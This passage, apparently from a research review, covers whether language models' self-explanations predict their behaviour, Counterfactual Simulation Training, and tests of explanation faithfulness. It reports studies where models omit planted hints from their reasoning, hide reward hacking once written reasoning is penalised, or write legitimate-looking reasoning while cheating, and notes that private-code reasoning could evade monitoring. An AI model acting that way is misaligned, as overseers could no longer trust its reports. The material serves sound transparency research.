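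They also swapped explanations between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 at different levels of reasoning. With reasoning turned off, self-explanations still had an advantage of 3.4 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 8.9 points for GPT-5.2, and more reasoning did not consistently increase it. Hidden notes therefore can't be the only cause. But the order of answer and explanation was random, so the explanation sometimes came first and could serve as the notes. Reporting the two orders separately would show whether the advantage remains when the model answers first.

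### Training an outsider on the same records

A stricter test gives the outsider records of the model's behaviour. Binder, Chua and colleagues introduced the usual design in *Looking Inward* (2024). They trained a model to predict properties of its own answers, and trained a second model to predict the same properties using the same records of the first model's behaviour. If the first model predicts itself better than the second does on new tasks, it may be using information that isn't in the records.

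The properties were simple, such as the second character of the model's output when asked to continue "Near the summits of Mount". After training, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama's correctly 31.8 per cent of the time. In the other direction, GPT-4o scored 49.4 per cent on itself and Llama scored 36.6 per cent on GPT-4o. Because each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other did, a difference in general ability can't explain both results. More data didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2 per cent after about 10,000 examples.

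Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. Llama would first work out internally that it would continue with "Fuji", and then read off the "u". This is a kind of privileged access, but it doesn't require knowing why the model would say "Fuji". Self-simulation also fits the failures they report. When the question concerned a long output, such as the sentiment of a film review the model would write, models did no better than guessing the most common answer, presumably because a long output is too much to simulate internally before answering.

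The advantage also disappeared on the task closest to self-explanation, predicting whether a hint or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" would change the model's answer. Llama predicted its own behaviour with 74.5 per cent accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5 per cent.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises a further objection to tests of this type. Two models may each be better at predicting themselves simply because their training data or learning tendencies differ, even if neither introspects. Testing in both directions rules out a difference in ability as the explanation, but it does not rule out these other differences.

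### Conflicting results with the same two models

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, found that Qwen 3 8B predicted how hints affected its own answers much better than another model did. They added a line such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions and trained both models to state whether Qwen's answer would change without the hint, and to what. Qwen got both parts right 83.4 per cent of the time, compared with 58.1 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained on the same data about Qwen.

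*Would this change your answer?* found that Qwen 3 8B and the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. With each model in turn as the target, both models trained on the same 23,944 examples about the target. They then predicted whether particular edits to a prompt would change the target's behaviour in the conversations collected by CHIVE.

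The designs differ in ways that could explain this. In the test with hints, Qwen can find out what it would answer without the hint by answering the question. Llama has to guess Qwen's answer, and its own answer is a poor guide whenever the two models disagree. Qwen named the correct new answer 90.6 per cent of the time and Llama 71.6 per cent. In the CHIVE test, the models have to predict how the frequency of a behaviour, usually a feature of a long response, would change over many samples, and neither can work that out by silently producing a single letter.

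Both models could also read the target's full response, which may have given them enough evidence. Claude Opus 4.8, which was not trained on either target and only read the conversations, did about as well as the trained models.

Self-simulation doesn't explain everything, though. The hint questions on which Binder and colleagues found no advantage resemble those of Li and colleagues. *Would this change your answer?* suggests that privileged access may be fragile. It also suggests that a model must learn the target's general tendencies before any private signal can help, and that this takes more data when the questions are varied.

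Li and colleagues' other experiments suggest that the advantage may depend on the explaining model being similar to the target, rather than being the target itself. They trained models to describe what activates particular features inside Llama 3.1 8B, and a judge model scored the descriptions out of 100. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 76.2 when describing its own features. Two closely related models did about as well, with the older Llama 3 8B averaging 77.0 and the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B averaging 77.1, while Qwen 3 8B averaged 70.3.

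In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found a case in which even a closely related model did worse than the model itself. They trained Qwen 3 8B on explanations of its original behaviour, which slightly changed that behaviour. On hint questions where the old and new behaviour required different explanations, the model gave the one that fitted its new behaviour 79 per cent of the time, although it had been trained on the old ones.

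They then trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen on the changed model's behaviour and explanations. This copy explained the changed model correctly 78.5 per cent of the time, compared with about 88 per cent for the changed model itself. Replacing parts of the changed model's activations had closely correlated effects (0.89) on its answers and its explanations, which suggests that the two share much of the same computation. These results are some of the best evidence for privileged access, but they again come from short answers to questions with a known hint, where self-simulation is easiest.

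### Agreement between models

When models behave similarly, privileged access can add little to predictions of their behaviour. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on a target model's activations to predict whether it would answer a question correctly. Classifiers that used another model's activations generally did about as well, partly because the models were right or wrong on the same questions about 80 per cent of the time for facts and 75 per cent for mathematics. On the questions where the models differed, using the target's own activations gave an advantage of about 5 per cent for facts but none for mathematics.

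The swap test could hide an advantage in the same way. Suppose the target and the outsider give the same answer to 80 per cent of the counterfactual inputs, and self-explanations have no advantage there. An average advantage of 1.2 percentage points in accuracy would then mean an advantage of 6 points on the remaining 20 per cent. Researchers could report the inputs on which the two disagree separately, but they would have to interpret the result carefully, because with yes-or-no answers an explanation that accurately described the outsider would mislead the simulator about the target every time.

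The activations may also contain information that the model doesn't put into words. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested what 12 models could say about their own behaviour on nine evaluations. In one, for each of several academic subjects, a model had to predict how often it would abandon a correct answer under pressure from a user. The researchers measured the correlation between the predicted and actual rates.

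Even when the models saw the exact test questions, their predictions about themselves had an average correlation of only 0.24 with their behaviour. Their predictions about "capable AI agents in general" did about as well, at 0.28. Averaging other models' predictions about themselves gave 0.35, although averaging removes some noise, which favours this method. In a fairer comparison, a single model's predictions fitted its own behaviour only 0.02 better than they fitted other models' behaviour.

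This wasn't because the models all behaved alike. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that the share of measurable variation specific to each model ranged from about 4 per cent for tests of ability to about 97 per cent for some tests of whether agents follow rules. An outside analyst, Claude Sonnet 4, also made better use of a target's behavioural history than the target did when given the same history, reaching a correlation of 0.28 compared with the target's 0.19.

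Unlike those of Binder and colleagues, these models were predicting general tendencies and had no training in doing so, so the results don't rule out privileged access to a particular answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions but neither universal nor reliable. That seems right, and so far the favourable conditions mostly involve short outputs that a model can work out internally.

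### Useful explanations without privileged access

Whether an explanation is useful is a separate question from whether it draws on privileged access. If reading a model's explanation helps someone predict the model better, the explanation is useful even if another model could have written the same text. For example, a hospital that wants its doctors to predict a diagnostic model's diagnoses does not need to know whether the model introspects.

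But if the target has no privileged access, there is less reason to get the explanation from it. An outside explainer might be cheaper to run, though the swap test doesn't show how cheap it could be, because the test's averages combine explainers ranging from Gemma 3 4B to Claude Opus 4.5. An outsider could also study thousands of the target's past decisions, whereas the outsiders in the swap test had studied none. Its explanations might also be less biased in the target's favour. Blandfort and Pawar found that models' estimates of their own harmful behaviour were 15 percentage points lower than their estimates for AI agents in general.

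For an ordinary user, the self-explanation is often the easiest option, because the target model is already running and has processed the case. The comparison with an outside model matters more to a developer considering an expensive programme to train a model to explain itself. The developer should first give the same records to an outside model and measure how much of the improvement it can match.

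## Can models be trained to give more predictive explanations?

Researchers can score an explanation by how well it lets a simulator predict the target model, then use that score as a reward in training. Hase and Potts (2026) tried this in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* on the reasoning that models write before they answer. The training made models much more open about hints planted in their prompts, but it barely helped simulators with ordinary questions. A higher score doesn't always mean better explanations, because the model itself may have become easier to predict or may have learned to write for one particular simulator.

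### Counterfactual Simulation Training

The method has five steps. The researchers carry out the first one once and repeat the other four in every round of training:

1. The researchers pair each question with a counterfactual one. In one version of the method, the original question contains a cue, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", and the counterfactual is the same question without the cue. In the other version, a language model writes a related question, for example by asking which item is the least common instead of the most common. Here the researchers look for questions on which the simulator and the target model disagree about the correct answer, so that the simulator can't do well by answering the question itself.
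2. The target model answers both questions and writes out its reasoning. It answers an original question once if the question contains a cue, and 16 times in the general version.
3. The simulator reads the original question, the reasoning and the answer, and predicts the answer to the counterfactual question. If it is right, the reasoning passes. The simulator also makes a prediction without the reasoning, for comparison.
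4. An untrained copy of the target model rewrites reasoning that failed, making up to ten attempts until the simulator predicts correctly. For planted cues, its instructions are to state openly that the cue influenced the answer.
5. The researchers train the target model to write the texts that passed and to avoid those that failed.

All the questions have two possible answers. The loss in the last step adds two terms:

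L = −R log p(r⁺, y⁺ | x) − 0.4 R log(1 − p(r⁻, y⁻ | x)).

Here x is the original question, r⁺ is reasoning that passed, r⁻ is reasoning that failed, and y⁺ and y⁻ are the answers that follow them. The full formula also has a small constant that keeps the second logarithm finite. The first term falls as the model becomes more likely to write the good text, and the second rises as it becomes more likely to write the bad text. The weight R is 5 when the reasoning changed the simulator's prediction from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

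One question is about how the Sun's pull on Mars would change if the Sun were twice as massive. A comment next to the wrong answer, "four times as much", marks it as correct. Before training, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b just wrote that this answer was correct. After training, it calculated that the pull would only double and wrote that the marked answer "seems wrong physically", but still chose it because of the comment. Hase and Potts don't penalise this choice, because they want the model to disclose its reliance on a cue whether or not that reliance is sensible. A simulator can use the new reasoning to predict that the model will answer correctly once the comment is removed.

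### Results on planted cues

Accuracy is a poor measure of whether a simulator can detect the influence of a cue. The cues that Hase and Potts reserved for testing changed 16 per cent of gpt-oss-120b's answers to a set of exam questions, so a simulator that always predicted "no influence" would be right 84 per cent of the time. They therefore use the geometric mean of two rates, or G-mean:

G-mean = √(recall × specificity).

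Recall is the share of influenced answers that the simulator flags, and specificity is the share of uninfluenced answers that it does not flag. A simulator that always predicts "no influence" has a recall of zero, so its G-mean is also zero. One that flags half of the influenced answers and 2 per cent of the others has a G-mean of √(0.5 × 0.98) = 70 per cent.

Training raised the G-mean for gpt-oss-120b by 35 points on the exam questions and by at least 31 points on each of four other datasets. On questions about whether one sentence implies another, recall rose from 12 to 87 per cent, with false alarms in fewer than 3 per cent of cases. The next table shows results for other models and harder tests.

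| Target model | Test | G-mean before | G-mean after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 235B | Cues in favour of an answer | 34% | 72% |
| Qwen 3 235B | Cues against an answer | 53% | 57% |
| Qwen 3 4B | Cues not used in training | 35% | 61% |
| Qwen 3 235B | Cues not used in training | 35% | 70% |
| gpt-oss-20b | New subject: science | 55% | 90% |
| gpt-oss-20b | New subject: everyday moral questions | 36% | 64% |
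| gpt-oss-20b | New subject: medical exams | 25% | 72% |

The smallest and largest Qwen models started with the same G-mean, but the largest gained more. A model of intermediate size did about as well as the largest. What the models learned also carried over to new cues and subjects.

It did not carry over to cues that argue against an answer, such as a comment that marks an option as incorrect. The model learned to explain perfectly how these cues influenced its answers to the training questions, but hardly improved on new questions. Hase and Potts compare this with earlier findings that language models handle negation badly.

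Asking for better reasoning was less effective than training. In the best of four prompts, Qwen 3 235B was told that a simulator would use its reasoning to predict its answer to a related question. This raised the G-mean by 11 points, whereas training raised it by 36. The model could therefore detect some of the cues' influence before training, but its reasoning usually didn't mention it.

Hase and Potts also compared their method with reinforcement learning alone, in which the model writes eight versions of its reasoning and training favours those that pass. Reinforcement learning alone took more than ten hours to reach a G-mean of 78 per cent, while the method with rewriting took two hours. On new cues, rewriting reached 81 per cent and reinforcement learning alone levelled off at about 67. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce admissions the model already makes occasionally, whereas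 the rewriter can add missing ones. Reinforcement learning alone also lengthened the reasoning from 137 words to 187, presumably because longer texts passed more often. The extra length was unnecessary, since the reasoning averaged 133 words with rewriting.

### Results on general questions

On general questions, training raised the simulator's accuracy by about 2 points. That can't be compared directly with a 35-point gain in G-mean. If a cue changes 16 per cent of answers, for example, raising recall by 75 points adds only 12 points of accuracy. But the 2-point gain is still small, and part of it didn't come from the reasoning.

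Comparing the simulator's accuracy with and without the reasoning separates the two sources. On sentence pairs, reading the reasoning added 1.5 points to the simulator's accuracy before training and 2.4 afterwards. On questions about justice, the benefit rose from 1.5 to 3 points. On everyday moral questions and legal questions, the simulator improved because the model's answers had become easier to predict, even without the reasoning. On the exam questions, accuracy fell slightly both with and without it.

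A variant of the cue experiment suggests why general questions are harder. Hase and Potts put the cue in the counterfactual question instead of the original one, so the model had to explain how it would react to a cue it hadn't seen. It learned to discuss one of the possible cues, but could only guess which one would appear. A model that explains its answer to a general question has the same problem, because it can't predict which feature of the question will change.

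The two versions of the training also didn't transfer to each other. A model that had learned to admit the influence of planted cues did not give more useful reasoning about general questions.

### Training on CHIVE investigations

CHIVE's experiments on surprising behaviour in real conversations provide more varied training data. *Would this change your answer?* uses them to train models on two tasks. In the first, the model reads its own conversation and a proposed edit to the prompt, then predicts, yes or no, whether the edit would change its behaviour. In the second, it writes a full report on why it behaved as it did, including the experiments that support each cause.

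The researchers trained Qwen 3 8B on about 37,000 yes-or-no questions from investigations by Claude Opus, and Qwen 3.5 397B on about 40,000 from investigations it had run on itself. They then tested both models on the hint questions described earlier, about whether removing a professor's or user's opinion from the prompt would change the answer. The training data did not target such questions. The table gives approximate accuracies, calculated from the rates of correct and incorrect yes replies. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

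| Target model | Source of the hint | Before training | After training | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | User's opinion | 50% | 87% | 78% |
| Qwen 3 8B | Cue in an exam question | 50% | 65% | 83% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | User's opinion | 50% | 56% | 65% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | Cue in an exam question | 59% | 72% | 80% |

Training helped in all four settings. Qwen 3 8B's replies about users' opinions went from carrying no information to carrying about 0.44 bits out of a possible 1. Both models also improved on new CHIVE investigations, including some based on conversations from an automated testing tool that supplied no training data. Their scores there were close to those of Opus, which had no training on either model.

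The paper acknowledges that this skill is of limited use. A user has to suspect a cause before asking about it, and anyone who can run the model can try the edit and see what happens. A written explanation could be more valuable because it might name a cause the user hadn't thought of.

Training on written reports was less successful. When explaining a particular answer, the larger model became better at citing the hint only when the hint had mattered, and its accuracy rose from 59 to 68 per cent. The smaller model didn't improve, although its explanations changed. Before training, it almost never mentioned the user's opinion. Afterwards, it cited that opinion in 84 per cent of the cases where the opinion had made a difference and in 82 per cent of those where it hadn't. A reader would have found the new explanations much more candid but learned almost nothing from them about whether the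 opinion had mattered.

The reports also had the mixed effect described earlier: they helped weak simulators but misled strong ones with specific claims that were often false.

### What the reward selects for

If a simulator predicts a model better after training, the model's explanations may have become more informative. In the question about the Sun and Mars, the model chose the same wrong answer before and after training, but only its reasoning after training showed why.

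The behaviour may instead have become simpler. A model that approves every loan application is perfectly predictable, whatever explanations it gives. Simpler behaviour raises the simulator's accuracy both with and without the explanations, so experimenters can detect the change by measuring accuracy in both conditions, as Hase and Potts did with the moral and legal questions.

Changes in behaviour to fit the stated reason are harder to detect. Suppose a model selects job applicants mainly by their degrees but writes that it cares about experience. Training could teach it to mention degrees or to select by experience. Either change might raise the simulator's accuracy with the explanation from 70 to 90 per cent and leave its accuracy without the explanation at 70. Hase and Potts conclude from a stable baseline that the gains on planted cues came from the reasoning and not from the answers.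 A stable baseline is good evidence against simplification, but it doesn't rule out that the behaviour changed to fit the explanation.

Their loss could encourage conformity because it makes the reasoning and the answer more likely together. A model trained on texts in which it defers to a professor may learn to admit deference, but also to defer more often. The weight R adds to this risk because the examples with the highest weight are mostly ones in which the model followed the cue. Reasoning can only correct the simulator's prediction if the simulator was wrong without it, which mostly happens when the cue changed the answer. Hase and Potts found that a weight above 5 could make models follow cues more often. A weight of 5 kept the rate roughly constant in large enough models, and a lower weight could reduce it while still improving predictions.

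Developers might welcome some conformity between a model's behaviour and its explanations. A hospital might prefer a diagnostic model that applies the criteria it states, provided those criteria are medically sound. But after this training, the hospital would be using a different model from the one it had tested, and the new explanations would not describe the old model's decisions.

Finally, the text may suit a particular simulator. The rewriter gets up to ten attempts at each text, and on general questions 70 to 80 per cent of texts pass. If each attempt had a 13 per cent chance of producing the right prediction by luck, about 75 per cent of texts would pass within ten attempts. Passing is therefore weak evidence that a rewritten text is more informative. In Hase and Potts's main experiments, the simulator that selected the training texts also judged the results, so learning to exploit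 that simulator's quirks would count as progress. This matters less for planted cues, since any competent reader can understand "I will defer to his judgment".

The CHIVE results show that relying on a single simulator could be misleading. Those models learned from written reports, not from a simulator's reward. But a developer who used a weak simulator to judge whether the training worked would have approved explanations that made strong simulators' predictions worse.

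### Pressure on written reasoning

Training that penalises what a model writes can make its reasoning less informative. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). In a small training run, separate from Google's production models, a penalty for reward hacking (taking shortcuts that earn a high score without properly doing the task) also affected the model's written reasoning.

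During this run, words associated with reward hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Anyone who read only the reasoning might have thought that the model had largely stopped taking shortcuts.

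If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 per cent, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts would then have risen from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. In a comparable run without the pressure on written reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about equally often throughout. This suggests that the pressure caused the change, although the comparison covers only two runs.

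Counterfactual Simulation Training rewards disclosure and doesn't punish the behaviour that the model discloses. But if a developer used the improved reasoning to find and penalise bad behaviour, the model could avoid the penalty by not disclosing that behaviour. This incentive would conflict with the reward for disclosure, and the result would depend on which was stronger.

Anwar and colleagues tested a reward that might counteract such pressure. In one experiment, a model could get full marks on difficult mathematics problems by giving any negative number as its answer, and a monitor penalised reasoning that looked like cheating. The model learned to write reasoning that looked legitimate while still cheating. They then added a reward based on the mutual information between reasoning and output, which is high when an answer is much more probable after its own reasoning than after other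 reasoning about the same problem. This reduced the cheating and made the reasoning more transparent.

The reward needs no simulator, so the model can't learn to exploit a simulator's weaknesses. But it relies on the model's own probabilities, so reasoning in a private code would score as well as plain English if the model could use the code. Reasoning that just stated the answer in advance could also score highly. Anwar and colleagues recognise this last risk but did not observe such reasoning in their experiments.

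### Telling the causes apart

Developers can try to hold behaviour fixed while they train the explanations. Hase and Potts added some of the counterfactual questions to the training data, along with the model's own answers, so that it would keep giving those answers. They did this for 80 per cent of the questions in the cue experiments but only 20 per cent in the general experiments, which may be one reason answers changed more in the general experiments. Because they collected new answers in every round, the model could also drift from its original behaviour.

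*Would this change your answer?* tested a more direct method on Qwen 3 8B, training the model to predict the effects of edits while penalising it for changing its word probabilities in ordinary conversations. The model's behaviour hardly changed, and it predicted the effects of edits about as well as a model trained without the penalty. A developer could therefore add this training last, after settling how the model should behave.

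Researchers still need to check whether the training changed the model's behaviour, and overall accuracy is not enough to show this. In one of Hase and Potts's tests, gpt-oss-120b answered 90.2 per cent of science and engineering questions correctly before training and 90.1 per cent afterwards. The model kept its ability, but two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time can disagree on as many as 20 per cent of questions. Researchers need to compare the two models' answers question by question, and to run the old model several times so that they don't mistake random variation for change.

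Researchers can also use the old model for a more informative test, which is whether the new explanations help a simulator predict the *old* model's answers. This test uses only original questions that both versions answer the same way. If training only changed the behaviour to match the explanations, the new explanations should predict the old behaviour no better than the old explanations do. The table shows what to expect if a single cause produced the whole improvement in the simulator's predictions.

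| Cause of the improvement | Accuracy without the explanation | Improvement with a different simulator | Improvement in predicting the old model |
|---|---|---|---|
| More informative explanations | Unchanged | Remains | Remains |
| Simpler behaviour | Rises | Remains | Disappears |
| Behaviour that fits the stated reason | Roughly unchanged | Remains | Disappears |
| Text tuned to one simulator | Unchanged | Disappears | Remains |

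Several causes may contribute, so the improvement may shrink without disappearing. The different simulator should be at least as strong as the one used in training, because a weaker one may fail to use a good explanation or may benefit from a bad one.

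## Is an explanation that predicts behaviour therefore faithful?

Suppose a bank uses a language model to decide on loans, and the model's explanations let staff predict most of its later decisions. The explanations could still give the wrong reasons for those decisions, and a true explanation might not improve the staff's predictions at all. Mayne and colleagues come close to saying that explanations this predictive are true when they describe an NSG of 1 as "perfectly faithful".

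### The case for yes

Mayne and colleagues argue that a faithful explanation should let an observer learn how a model makes its decisions. The model will probably apply the same criteria to similar patients, so an observer who knows the criteria should predict its decisions better. They compare self-explanations to the simple models that LIME fits to a classifier. On this view, a self-explanation is also a simple model of a complicated one, written in prose, and should be tested in the same kind of way.

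Jacovi and Goldberg found similar reasoning behind many earlier tests, which they trace to three assumptions:

1. Two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process.
2. A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
3. Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently.

The first assumption links prediction to faithfulness, because it implies that if a reader who follows the explanation makes the same decisions as the model, the explanation must describe the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg write that researchers rely on these assumptions, but leave open whether they are true.

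They also note that faithfulness is much easier to disprove than to prove, because a single counterexample can refute an explanation, while a proof might require checking every possible input. An explanation simpler than the model must leave something out, so a determined critic will nearly always find a counterexample. This is one of their reasons for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree.

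### Barometers and flagpoles

Philosophers of science had a similar debate in the mid-twentieth century. Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim argued in 1948 that to explain an event is to derive it from general laws and particular conditions. On this view, explanation and prediction have the same logical form. An astronomer can use the same calculation to explain last year's eclipse and to predict next year's.

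The barometer is a standard counterexample. A falling barometer predicts a storm but doesn't cause one, and holding the needle still wouldn't prevent the storm. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) uses this example to distinguish observational questions, about what is likely to happen given what we have seen, from interventional questions, about what would happen if we changed something. A barometer helps answer observational questions about the weather, but to answer interventional ones we need to know what produces it.

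A barometer can be wrong, but even perfect predictions don't necessarily explain what they predict. For example, when the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a flagpole that casts a 10-metre shadow must be 10 metres tall. The calculation always works, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is that tall.

Hempel later split the thesis into two claims. He still defended the first, that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction, but left open the second, that every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation. The barometer and flagpole examples count against the second claim, which we would need to infer that a predictive self-explanation is faithful.

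### A lender that uses postcodes

Suppose a lender's model approves everyone from certain postcodes and rejects everyone else, but always explains its decisions by the applicant's income. Half of the applicants live in the favoured postcodes and half have high incomes. For 90 per cent of all applicants, income and postcode would lead to the same decision.

A reader who believes the explanation will predict approval for high incomes and rejection for low ones, and will be right for 90 per cent of applicants. If the reader could only have guessed without it, the explanation raises accuracy from 50 to 90 per cent, an NSG of 80 per cent. The explanation is false, yet its score is more than twice the highest overall score in Mayne and colleagues' study.

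The result changes if the experimenter pairs incomes with postcodes at random, or tests only applicants whose income and postcode point to different decisions. The table also shows how many bits per decision the explanation saves a reader who always gives the predicted answer a 90 per cent probability. The last column is for a reader who knows the true rule.

| Test applicants | Accuracy with "income" | NSG | Bits saved per decision | Accuracy with "postcode" |
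|---|---|---|---|---|
| As they occur naturally | 90% | 80% | 0.53 | 100% |
| Income and postcode independent | 50% | 0% | −0.74 | 100% |
| Income and postcode in conflict | 0% | −100% | −2.32 | 100% |

On natural data, the true explanation scores only ten points higher than the false one. An experimenter who has only the false explanation might attribute the missing ten points to the simulator's mistakes or to randomness in the model.

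Real records contain plausible combinations of features, which is why Mayne and colleagues use them as test inputs, but they also preserve the correlations that let a false explanation predict decisions correctly. Some pairs of real applicants will differ in postcode but not in income, and the explanation will predict wrongly when that difference changes the decision. But if such pairs are rare, they hardly affect the average. To test faithfulness, experimenters should look for these pairs and report the results separately.

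Suppose readers given a true explanation predict correctly 95 per cent of the time, because they make occasional mistakes, while readers given a false explanation based on a correlated feature are right 90 per cent of the time on natural data. Each correct prediction then favours the true explanation by only 95 to 90, and twenty in a row favour it by about 3 to 1. If the two features are independent in the test data, readers given the false explanation are right only 50 per cent of the time, and five correct predictions in a row favour the true explanation by about 25 to 1.

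The false explanation is most harmful to people who act on it. A rejected applicant who is told that their income was too low might find a better-paid job and apply again, but the model will reject them again if they still live at the same address. Yet an observer who uses the same explanation to predict the lender's decisions is right nine times out of ten.

### Different mechanisms with the same behaviour

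Suppose a second lender's model also cites income, and the explanation predicts its decisions even when income and postcode conflict. This is good evidence that the decisions depend on income, but it doesn't show how the model reaches them. One model might compare each income with a threshold of £30,000, while another might look up the income in a memorised table of verdicts. If both give the same answer for every applicant, any explanation will predict both equally well, including "I compared your income with a threshold", which is true only of the first.

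*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) makes this argument about models in science. Two models can match a phenomenon everywhere and still differ in structure. According to the paper, this is ordinary in machine learning, where many mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Researchers can add information about structure through the training data, the design of the model or the interpretation of its output. For example, they can curate medical images so that an image's source no longer indicates the diagnosis. The knowledge of structure then comes from those choices, not from the match in behaviour.

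Jacovi and Goldberg's first assumption is therefore false if taken literally. They also state an odd corollary of it, that an interpretation method is unfaithful if it gives different interpretations of two models that make the same decisions. A method that correctly distinguished the threshold from the memorised table would count as unfaithful.

In practice, two models usually agree only on the inputs someone has tried. The table might have no entry for incomes above £1 million, so the two models might treat a very rich applicant differently. The lender's mechanism therefore matters to a bank that plans to use the model in a new market, even if an applicant with an ordinary income has no reason to care about it.

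### Decisions that conform to explanations

A false explanation can also become predictive because the model later acts on it. Suppose the lender's model rejects one applicant because of their postcode but gives income as the reason. If that statement is still in the conversation when the next application arrives, the model may judge the second applicant by income to stay consistent. The explanation would then predict the second decision but still be false about the first. Using a new session for each question prevents this, though training the model on a reward for predictability could permanently shift its behaviour to match its explanations.

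*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* deliberately makes answers conform to explanations. It distinguishes incomplete explanations, which omit something that influenced the answer, from unsound ones, which cite something that had no influence. Its method, the removal wrapper, addresses incomplete explanations. The target model first answers a question and explains its answer. A second model deletes every fact that the explanation didn't cite as an influence. The target model then answers the shortened question in a new session, and the user receives only this second answer with its explanation.

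If the lender's model cited only income, the wrapper would delete the postcode and the model would have to decide without it. The new explanation could then be a complete account of the new decision, but the first decision, which depended on the postcode, would remain unexplained. This would suit a bank that wants to stop using postcodes, but it would not help an auditor who wants to know why the model rejected last year's applicants.

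The method can also fail if the second model deletes the wrong facts or the target model cites different facts the second time. The wrapper doesn't fix unsound explanations, since a fact that the model cites but doesn't use stays in the question.

### Faithful explanations that don't improve predictions

Hempel's other claim, that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction, has exceptions too. The philosopher Michael Scriven gave the example of paresis, a late stage of syphilis that affects the brain. Only people with untreated syphilis develop it, so syphilis explains a patient's paresis. But most of them never do, so a doctor who knew only about the syphilis would not have predicted paresis.

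A more common case with self-explanations is a reason the reader already knew. If a model rejects an applicant with no income and cites the lack of income, the explanation may be accurate, but most readers would have assumed it anyway. Their predictions stay the same, so the simulatability gain is zero.

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) also point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that an explanation can follow a model's decision process closely and still be too technical to support a decision. A statement that a diagnosis depended on a weighted sum of 40 laboratory values might be right, but few doctors could do the sum in their heads. A reader who could do it might predict the model perfectly from the same statement. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* describes simulatability as a special case of faithfulness in which the predictor has to be a person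 or a language model. In the diagnosis example, the explanation's simulatability therefore depends on whether that predictor can do the sum.

A gain of zero is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is unfaithful. A negative gain is stronger evidence, but a faithful explanation can also produce one. If an explanation correctly lists a patient's age as a factor against him, a reader may wrongly expect the same decision for every older patient, including those whose excellent test results outweigh their age.

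### What other tests detect

The best-known tests of faithfulness add a hint to the question, a method that Turpin and colleagues introduced in 2023. The experimenter selects the questions on which the model switches to the hinted answer, and an explanation passes if it mentions the hint. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic applied the method to models that reason before answering. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 per cent of the time.

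Matton and colleagues (2025) edited meaningful facts that were already in the question. In one example, which *A Removal Based Approach* reproduces, GPT-3.5 had to choose between two candidates for a nursing job. It chose candidate A, a man, in 26 per cent of 100 trials. Swapping the candidates' genders raised this to 70 per cent, but none of the explanations credited gender. They mostly cited the candidates' traits and skills, or their ages. The researchers calculated the correlation between each fact's effect on the answers and how often the explanations credited it.

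Lanham and colleagues (2023) altered the model's written reasoning instead of the question. They cut it short or inserted mistakes, then checked whether the answer changed. If it didn't, the model probably hadn't relied on that part of the text. In a summary of their own work, Mayne, Kang and colleagues call this reliance causal faithfulness. They contrast it with explanatory faithfulness, which is whether the text accurately describes the reasoning. A reason written after the answer can't have caused it, but may still describe the reasoning accurately. They expect future models to do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so they want a measure that doesn't require the text to have caused the answer.

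The table compares these tests with the simulation test. It also includes CC-SHAP, which compares the parts of the input that influence the answer with those that influence the explanation.

| Test | What a bad result suggests | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Planted cue | The explanation omits the cue | Any influence other than the cue |
| Concept edits | The explanations omit influential facts or cite irrelevant ones | How the facts combine |
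| Altered reasoning | The answer didn't depend on the written reasoning | Whether the reasoning is an accurate description |
| CC-SHAP | The answer and the explanation depend on different parts of the input | A false statement about the right part of the input |
| Simulation | Readers learn nothing or draw wrong conclusions | A false reason that is correlated with the true one |

*A Removal Based Approach* applied three of these tests to the same models, using questions on which a planted hint had originally changed the model's answer. It compared the unmodified model, the model instructed to ignore the user's opinion, and the removal wrapper.

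| Model and method | Mentions the hint | Concept-edit correlation | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B, unmodified | 22.5% | 0.27 | −8.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, with instruction | 1.9% | 0.48 | −2.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, with wrapper | 100% | 0.87 | 21.1% |
| Gemma 4 12B, unmodified | 12.0% | 0.34 | −19.0% |
| Gemma 4 12B, with instruction | 0% | 0.57 | 8.3% |
| Gemma 4 12B, with wrapper | 100% | 0.92 | 12.5% |

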